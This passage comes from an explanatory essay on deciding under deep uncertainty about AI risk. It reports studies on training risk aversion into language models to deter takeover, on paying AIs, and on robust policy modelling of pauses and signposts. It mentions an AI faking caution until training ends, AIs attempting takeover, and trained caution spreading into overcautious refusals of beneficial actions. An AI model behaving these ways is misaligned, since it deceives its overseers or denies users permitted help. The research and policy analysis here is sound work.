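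Developers would therefore have to train caution in, and they can afford to do so only with small sums. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested whether this caution carries over to larger ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to \$100, then offered it choices with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Each test included a "Cooperate" option with a better chance of a moderate gain and a riskier option with a much higher average payoff.

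| Method | How it works | Chose "Cooperate" at the highest stakes |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns from worked risk-averse answers | About 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but in some questions two or three options are equally good | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns to prefer the risk-averse answer in each pair | 52% |
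| Activation steering | Researchers adjust the model's internal activity while it runs | 39% |

Similar effects appeared in two other sizes of Qwen and in models from Google and Meta. A separate model trained to grade answers scored the risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time, but recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. A model that cooperates 70% of the time has only about a 3% chance of cooperating on ten independent occasions in a row.

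In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), again including Thornley, tried a less direct method on four newer models, two of them versions of Qwen. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained each model to behave as it would when given the description. The training did not include menus of gambles with stated odds. When the researchers changed the format of the test, for example by hiding the choice inside a larger task, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the risk-averse choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original gambles.

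On Google's Gemma models, though, training on the gambles worked at least as well, and the larger Gemma became too cautious on every question close to the borderline. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which nobody had intended.

These tests use hypothetical choices, mostly with stated odds, whereas an AI considering a takeover would have to estimate the odds itself. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that an AI might be cautious when gambling but reckless when deciding whether to rebel. They suggest paying AIs during ordinary training and setting each payment so that the behaviour that earns the most reward is also best for an agent with the intended utility function. The trainers would not need to know what odds the AI assigned. But an AI that already had ambitious goals could fake caution until training was over, and no experiment has yet ruled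 that out.

### Would such an agent still be useful?

A cautious agent might be a poor choice for ambitious work, such as running a large company or negotiating a slowdown in AI development, because that work involves taking risks. An AI that works for pay may also do its job only as well as its employers can measure. This problem is worst in alignment research, where a bad plan can look sound for years.

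Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI would be risk-averse only about its own resources. Hedge-fund traders are usually cautious with their own money, but their employers design bonuses that lead them to make nearly risk-neutral decisions with the fund's money. Developers could do the same with an AI. For work that is hard to check, they could promise to pay the AI once they can judge the work. In the main example, a payment five years away would have to be about \$633 instead of \$394. Developers could also audit a sample of the work in depth, or have another AI argue against it.

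The reply is convincing when the quality of the work eventually becomes clear and the AI expects its employers to notice. It is weaker for research whose faults might appear only when a more powerful system fails. For the deal to work, the AI must think that good work is more likely to earn the payment than bad work is to either earn it or lead to a takeover.

Risk aversion creates a further problem if the AI cares about human welfare as well as resources. If it is equally risk-averse about both, it might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help everyone, because following the instruction added a tiny risk of a hellish future. It might even try to cause human extinction to prevent something worse, as in Pettigrew's argument. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

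### Whose attitude to risk?

An agent that acts for someone else also needs an attitude to the risks that person bears. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) imagine Nate and Kate, who both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a dull one. Both believe they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant and are certain to get one at the dull restaurant. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant and Kate books the dull one. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds could not choose correctly for both.

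One way to design an AI agent is as a proxy that copies its user's attitude to risk, as a personal assistant might. Another is as an off-the-shelf tool whose attitude to risk is set or tightly limited by its developers. Developers have reasons to set limits even on a proxy, because a reckless agent can harm other people and expose the developers to legal and moral blame.

Some models already treat gambles differently when choosing for a person than when choosing for themselves. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Kimi K3 would give up a gamble worth 10 tokens on average for about 9.6 guaranteed tokens when choosing for itself, but for as few as 7.8 when choosing for a person. Four of the nine models they tested made no clear distinction.

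Thornley and MacAskill's proposal depends on keeping the two attitudes separate. An adviser that managed a client's savings with $\alpha=0.01$ would give up millions of dollars to avoid an ordinary investment risk. But when Zhang and colleagues trained their models to be cautious, the caution partly carried over to decisions about a user's money. They tested for this as a sign that the training generalised, but for many users it would be a fault.

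### Wrong goals and wrong beliefs

Risk aversion limits the harm an AI might do by pursuing the wrong goals, but it does not correct a wrong model of the world. A risk-averse agent acts on its own probabilities, so it will still fail to avoid a danger it badly underestimates. An infra-Bayesian agent instead plans for the worst case.

The exponential function gives some protection against small errors in the agent's model. At $\alpha=0.01$, it amounts to Hansen and Sargent's rule applied to dollars with $\lambda$ at \$100, so the agent behaves as though it slightly distrusted its model. Suppose an action earns \$40 but might cost the agent \$1,000. The agent refuses if its model puts the chance of the loss above about 1 in 67,000. But it goes ahead if its model puts the chance at one in a million when the true chance is one in ten. A utility function over the agent's own wealth also leaves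 out any loss that would fall on other people.

Payments can also fail to deter an AI whose beliefs are wrong. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of taking over but believes the chance is 60%, and believes its developers are 51% likely to pay. No offer will stop it from trying, and even a failed attempt could kill many people.

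## Robustness methods applied to AI strategy

Even if developers could make AI agents cautious, governments and laboratories would still have to decide how fast to build them and how to respond if something goes wrong. Robust Decision Making (RDM) seems well suited to these decisions because experts disagree so widely about the odds. But no full RDM study of AI strategy seems to exist yet. RAND lists water, energy and coastal resilience among the areas where it uses the method. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal, says its author had seen no computational exploratory modelling in AI governance. There are a few computer models of AI policy, and a larger number of papers that use RDM's ideas but argue mainly in words.

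### Computer models of AI policy

Three papers from October and November 2026 are probably the closest work to an RDM study. They model how a leading laboratory divides its computing power among making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a model by Gan in which the danger has two sources. Keeping an AI system in use carries some risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with every gain in capability, because nobody yet knows its properties. Pausing capability research stops the training risk and lets safety research continue, but the monthly risk keeps adding up.

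*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares ways to slow a laboratory down when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. Several come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts. One is to reserve minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. That would leave 5% for capability research, a tenth of its share at full speed. Another is to require the laboratory to use a model several months old for capability research, so that its newest AI cannot speed up the work.

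Extra computing power for safety may achieve less than its size suggests. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), raising the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The figures fit a formula in which half of the learning needs no computing power and the rest grows with the square root of the safety share $s$:

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{s/5\%}$$

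Suppose a laboratory stopped capability research, which used half of its computing power, and gave that half to safety. The safety share would rise from 5% to 55%, but learning would be only 2.2 times as fast, if the formula still holds at that share.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. It maps which outcomes are stable under different conditions, including the gap between the states' capabilities and the size of the winner's advantage. Under some conditions, racing is the only stable outcome. Under others, both states would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other will race while it pauses. Inspections that prove both are pausing should help in the second case and would probably do little in the first. An RDM analyst would look for the conditions that separate these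 cases, because they affect whether inspections are likely to help.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) applies a worst-case rule and proves its result mathematically. A regulator must control research on a risky technology without knowing how the developer will learn whether the technology is safe. Under a simple tax on research, the worst case is that bad news arrives so slowly that the developer stays just optimistic enough to continue. The best protection is a fixed tax with a hard limit on research. A regulator that is also learning can move the limit as its confidence changes.

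Other researchers have explored AI futures through games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played over four years and concludes that races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most work at least as well as people) has run hundreds of simulations of disruption caused by advanced AI. Players may think of moves that a modeller would miss. But each group plays differently, so games are a poor way to compare several plans across the same futures.

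### Recommendations supported mainly by argument

The Effective Altruism Forum series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* introduces computational methods to AI governance researchers. It recommends simulating how developers, regulators and the public interact, then searching for policies that do well on several measures at once. It suggests what such a model could contain but gives no results from one.

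In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) says he thinks predictions can undermine trust when experts are sure to be surprised. He recommends using several models and developing robust solutions with decision-makers and the public. The paper is about the rapid growth of human activity over 75 years, so it supports this general approach but not any particular AI policy.

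Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that laboratories' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and include little about how to respond together if prevention fails. Even a safeguard that works 99% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent trials. Mengesha therefore proposes that a public authority keep a register of scenarios. Laboratories, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans that set out what would make them act and what they would do. The authority would look for gaps between the plans, and companies could post bonds that they would lose if they broke their promises.

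Mengesha supports the register with examples from nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure, where organisations agree in advance on whom to notify and how to coordinate. Mengesha also cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster, and cooperation collapsed when the players did not know how much was enough. The experiments are good evidence that uncertainty about thresholds can prevent cooperation, but they don't test whether a register would restore it. Mengesha accepts that expected-value calculations still favour prevention for existential risks, and argues only that some additional effort would do more good elsewhere.

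In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) come closer to an RDM analysis. They ask which capabilities a government would need in 28 scenarios, covering loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber attacks that use AI. To avoid choosing only familiar scenarios, they vary three yes-or-no features within each class of scenario, such as whether anyone intends the harm. They rate each capability in each scenario and apply several decision rules to the same ratings.

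Under most of the rules, the top priorities are mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. A government could therefore start on both before settling its attitude to risk. The priorities differ only under a rule that counts just the capabilities that would change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, containing AI systems already in use qualifies in 32% of scenarios, the highest share, and mobilising institutions qualifies in 4%.

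These results are very preliminary. The team did the ratings itself and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice. Mengesha and colleagues also concede that weighting every scenario equally is not neutral. The choice of scenarios can matter a lot. For example, 12 of the 15 scenarios on an American national planning list concerned terrorism.

Their most worrying finding is that some loss-of-control scenarios require 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. A government that had prepared most of these capabilities could still have no adequate response.

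*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of when AGI will arrive and recommends using them to choose scenarios worth preparing for, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. The recommendation is based on a literature review that language models largely drafted under the direction of RAND researchers.

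Sarma and colleagues also weigh a common argument for preparing early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe, but if it arrives in 2050, the early preparations will still have some use. They object that this reasoning can justify almost any amount of spending. Badly designed rules can also protect large companies from competition and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. They favour spending on things that should be useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. That is plausible, but a simulation could show how much to spend on each.

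### Three strategies that aim to be robust

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry and infrastructure harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than race to AGI or restrict progress towards it. They take inspiration from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also makes resilience and risk management central to national AI strategy.

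Another proposal, Radical Optionality, is for governments to invest heavily now in the information, staff and legal powers they might need, and to hold off on strict rules until they know more.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to transform society over decades, recommend building resilience and reducing uncertainty. They want governments to fund research on risks, monitor how people use AI and collect reports of failures. They also prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They therefore oppose non-proliferation, meaning limits on which organisations may have powerful AI. They think such limits would be hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on a few companies whose failures could affect everyone.

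"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that not all of its recommendations are equally robust. Early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers should help in any future. Competition and the open release of models should help if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control.

All three proposals rest mainly on argument and historical comparison rather than on tests across many futures. Comparing them across even four futures shows some differences. The entries below are judgements based on what each strategy aims to do.

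| Future | AGI Rideout | Radical Optionality | Resilience and reducing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, danger from people | Works, with some unnecessary defence spending | Works, with some unused powers | Works |
| Slow progress, danger from AI itself | Depends on others to solve alignment | Works if governments use their powers | Works if early failures are small and visible |
| Fast progress, danger from people | Works if the defences are ready | Works if governments act quickly | Probably too slow |
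| Fast progress, danger from AI itself | Fails | Works only if governments act on forecasts | Fails, and open models may make it worse |

The last row contains the main objection to resilience. Resilience means absorbing a shock, recovering and learning from it, which requires people to remain in control afterwards. If Christiano is right about the risk of an AI takeover within three years, society may not get a second chance. Many preparations would also come too late. Sarma and colleagues, who favour a similar approach, concede that events could overtake most of their research agenda on the shortest timelines.

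Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that resilience also makes a takeover harder. An AI system that wanted power would need to break into computers, acquire money or manufacture weapons, and better defences would obstruct each of these. Narayanan also makes an exception for discontinuities such as recursive self-improvement, but after one occurs, it may be too late to replace a strategy that took years to build. Someone who gives the last row a substantial probability therefore needs a policy that also slows or limits development, and would have to accept its drawbacks in the other three rows.

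### Signposts when progress is fast

An adaptive plan could avoid some of those drawbacks by restricting development only when a signpost shows this is needed. The Californian water agency reviewed its plan every five years, but AI strategists would need to review theirs far more often. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase them tenfold in a year. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI system completes half the time.

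Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. The longest time horizon METR had measured for a public model was 27 hours in November 2026. If the trend continues, the horizon will reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, in less than six months. Sarma and colleagues cited an earlier estimate that horizons were doubling every seven months. At that rate, reaching 80 hours would take 11 months.

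The speed matters because a signpost has to leave time for a response. Suppose a government considers AI dangerous once its time horizon reaches a working month, or 160 hours, and needs $L$ months to put restrictions in place. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, the government should act when it reaches

$$160\times2^{-L/d}\ \text{hours}$$

A government that needs 12 months to respond should act when the measurement reaches 49 hours if the doubling time is seven months, and at 16 hours if it is 3.6 months. At 27 hours, a government that believes the doubling time is seven months can wait another six months, while one that believes it is 3.6 months is already almost three months late. Two officials who agree about the danger, the measurement and the response could therefore still disagree about whether to act, because they believe different doubling times.

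Preparing the response in advance would reduce this disagreement. If restrictions took only one month to put in place, the two thresholds would be about 145 and 132 hours, and neither official would want to act yet. Having laws, inspectors and agreements with cloud companies ready therefore makes a plan less dependent on forecasts. This is probably the strongest argument for Radical Optionality.

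The measurement can also be wrong. METR warns that capabilities are becoming harder to measure, and an error by a factor of two amounts to 3.6 months of progress. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* points out that if every party keeps an area secret, a signpost in that area may be visible only when it is already time to react.

Companies may therefore have to act on expectations rather than observations. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. This design is sensible because waiting to observe the acceleration might leave too little time, but it makes the signpost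 depend on forecasts, which the experts disagree about.

A decision to act early then requires a probability. Let $p$ be the probability that the danger will arrive before the response is ready, $c$ the cost of acting unnecessarily and $K$ the cost of acting too late. The expected cost of waiting is higher if

$$pK>(1-p)c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p>\frac{c}{c+K}$$

If acting too late is nine times as bad as acting unnecessarily, the government should act once $p$, the probability that waiting would mean acting too late, exceeds 10%. Sarma and colleagues avoid this calculation by advising that security policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Somebody must still decide which timelines are plausible, and the shortest one proposed might justify acting immediately.

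Sarma and colleagues also warn against automatic tripwires. AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years. No single milestone of this kind dramatically changed policy, partly because people dispute what a milestone means once AI reaches it. They therefore want indicators to prompt a reassessment rather than a fixed response. This leaves more room for judgement but gives up much of the protection of agreeing on a response in advance.

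### Futures that nobody has listed

A danger that nobody has thought of has no signpost, and both Bayesian and RDM calculations leave it out. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose a regular process for moving events from the third group into the second.

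One team writes detailed scenarios of catastrophes, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers then receive a summary, and the process repeats. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, given the wind speed and the amount of explosive.

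Carpenter and colleagues use a model in which catastrophes occur at random and each causes a loss of random size. In the simplest version, the expected yearly loss is the expected number of events in a year multiplied by the average loss. Suppose past AI incidents point to a loss of \$2 billion a year, and underwriters give a possible \$500 billion attack a 1% chance each year. Including the attack adds \$5 billion to the expected loss, for a total of \$7 billion, most of which an estimate based only on past incidents would miss.

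The process can also reduce exaggerated fears, because spelling out each step of a scenario may show that it is very unlikely. Keeping the two teams independent, as Carpenter and colleagues want, should help, since people who have invented a vivid story may overrate its chances. But the underwriters would still have to estimate the odds of events that have never happened, and would face the same disagreements as other experts. An RDM analyst could use the scenarios without these estimates.

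Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their process cannot eliminate the unimagined group. Two teams of writers could roughly estimate its size with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team lists 40 kinds of catastrophe and the other lists 30, with 20 on both lists. Together they have found 50, and the estimated total is $40\times30/20=60$, so about 10 are missing. The estimate is valid only if the teams work independently. If they have read the same papers, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Similarly, if many think tanks adapted the same software model of AI policy, anything it left out could make all their plans fail together.

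### A sketch of an RDM study of alignment policy

An RDM study of alignment policy could begin by sorting its contents into the usual four lists.

| List | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties | Risk from training stronger AI, productivity of safety research, monthly risk from models in use, how far behind rivals are, whether failures give warning |
| Levers | A pause, minimum shares of computing power for safety, limits on using the most capable models, inspections agreed with rivals |
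| Relationships | A takeoff model such as Gan's, a model of rivalry between states, and a model in which society adopts AI slowly |
| Measures | Chance of catastrophe, benefits lost through delay, concentration of power |

The relationships include more than one model because Christiano and Narayanan disagree about more than the numbers.

Eighteen futures are enough to show how the search for failures works, though a real study would run thousands. Suppose a laboratory is considering a 12-month pause before it trains much stronger systems. The training has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe without the pause, and safety research during the pause lowers this to 10%, 25% or 40%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes 40% for a 12-month pause in its main case and 10% in its lower case. The other figures here are invented.

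The pause also means another year of relying on current models, which cause a catastrophe with a probability of 0.1%, 1% or 2% a month. Assume that if the training succeeds, the new systems end this danger too. If $h$ is the monthly risk and $q$ is the risk from training after the pause, the total risk is

$$1-(1-h)^{12}(1-q)$$

In nine of the futures, every rival either joins the pause or is more than a year behind:

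| Risk from training after the pause | Monthly risk 0.1% | Monthly risk 1% | Monthly risk 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 20% | 29% |
| 25% | 26% | 34% | 41% |
| 40% | 41% | 47% | 53% |

In the other nine, a rival less than a year behind does not pause and trains the stronger systems first, with the original 50% risk. The pause then adds a year of monthly risk without lowering that 50%.

The pause counts as failing if the total risk is at least 50%, which is no better than not pausing. It fails in 10 of the 18 futures. The condition "a close rival keeps going" describes nine of these failures and none of the successes, so it has a coverage of 90% and a density of 100%. The remaining failure occurs when safety research is unproductive and current models are dangerous. As in the water study, changing one assumption at a time would probably not have revealed this failure.

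These conditions suggest two changes to the strategy. First, limits on how customers use current models could cut the monthly risk from 2% to 1%, which would lower the total in the worst cell from 53% to 47%. Second, to address rivals, the laboratory could make the pause depend on inspections or end it before the nearest rival catches up. Ending it in time would require a signpost for the rival's progress, which the rival has an incentive to hide.

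All 18 futures assume a 50% risk without a pause, a figure Narayanan and Kapoor would reject, so the analyst should vary it too. The thresholds below assume that no close rival keeps going and that safety research reduces the training risk by the same proportions as before. If the research is highly productive and the monthly risk is 0.1%, the pause lowers the total risk whenever the risk without it is above about 1.5%. If the research is unproductive and the monthly risk is 2%, the threshold is about 58%. Experts who put the risk without a pause at 5% and at 50% could therefore both support the pause in the first case and both oppose it in the second, so they might learn more by studying current models and safety research than by arguing about the 50% figure.
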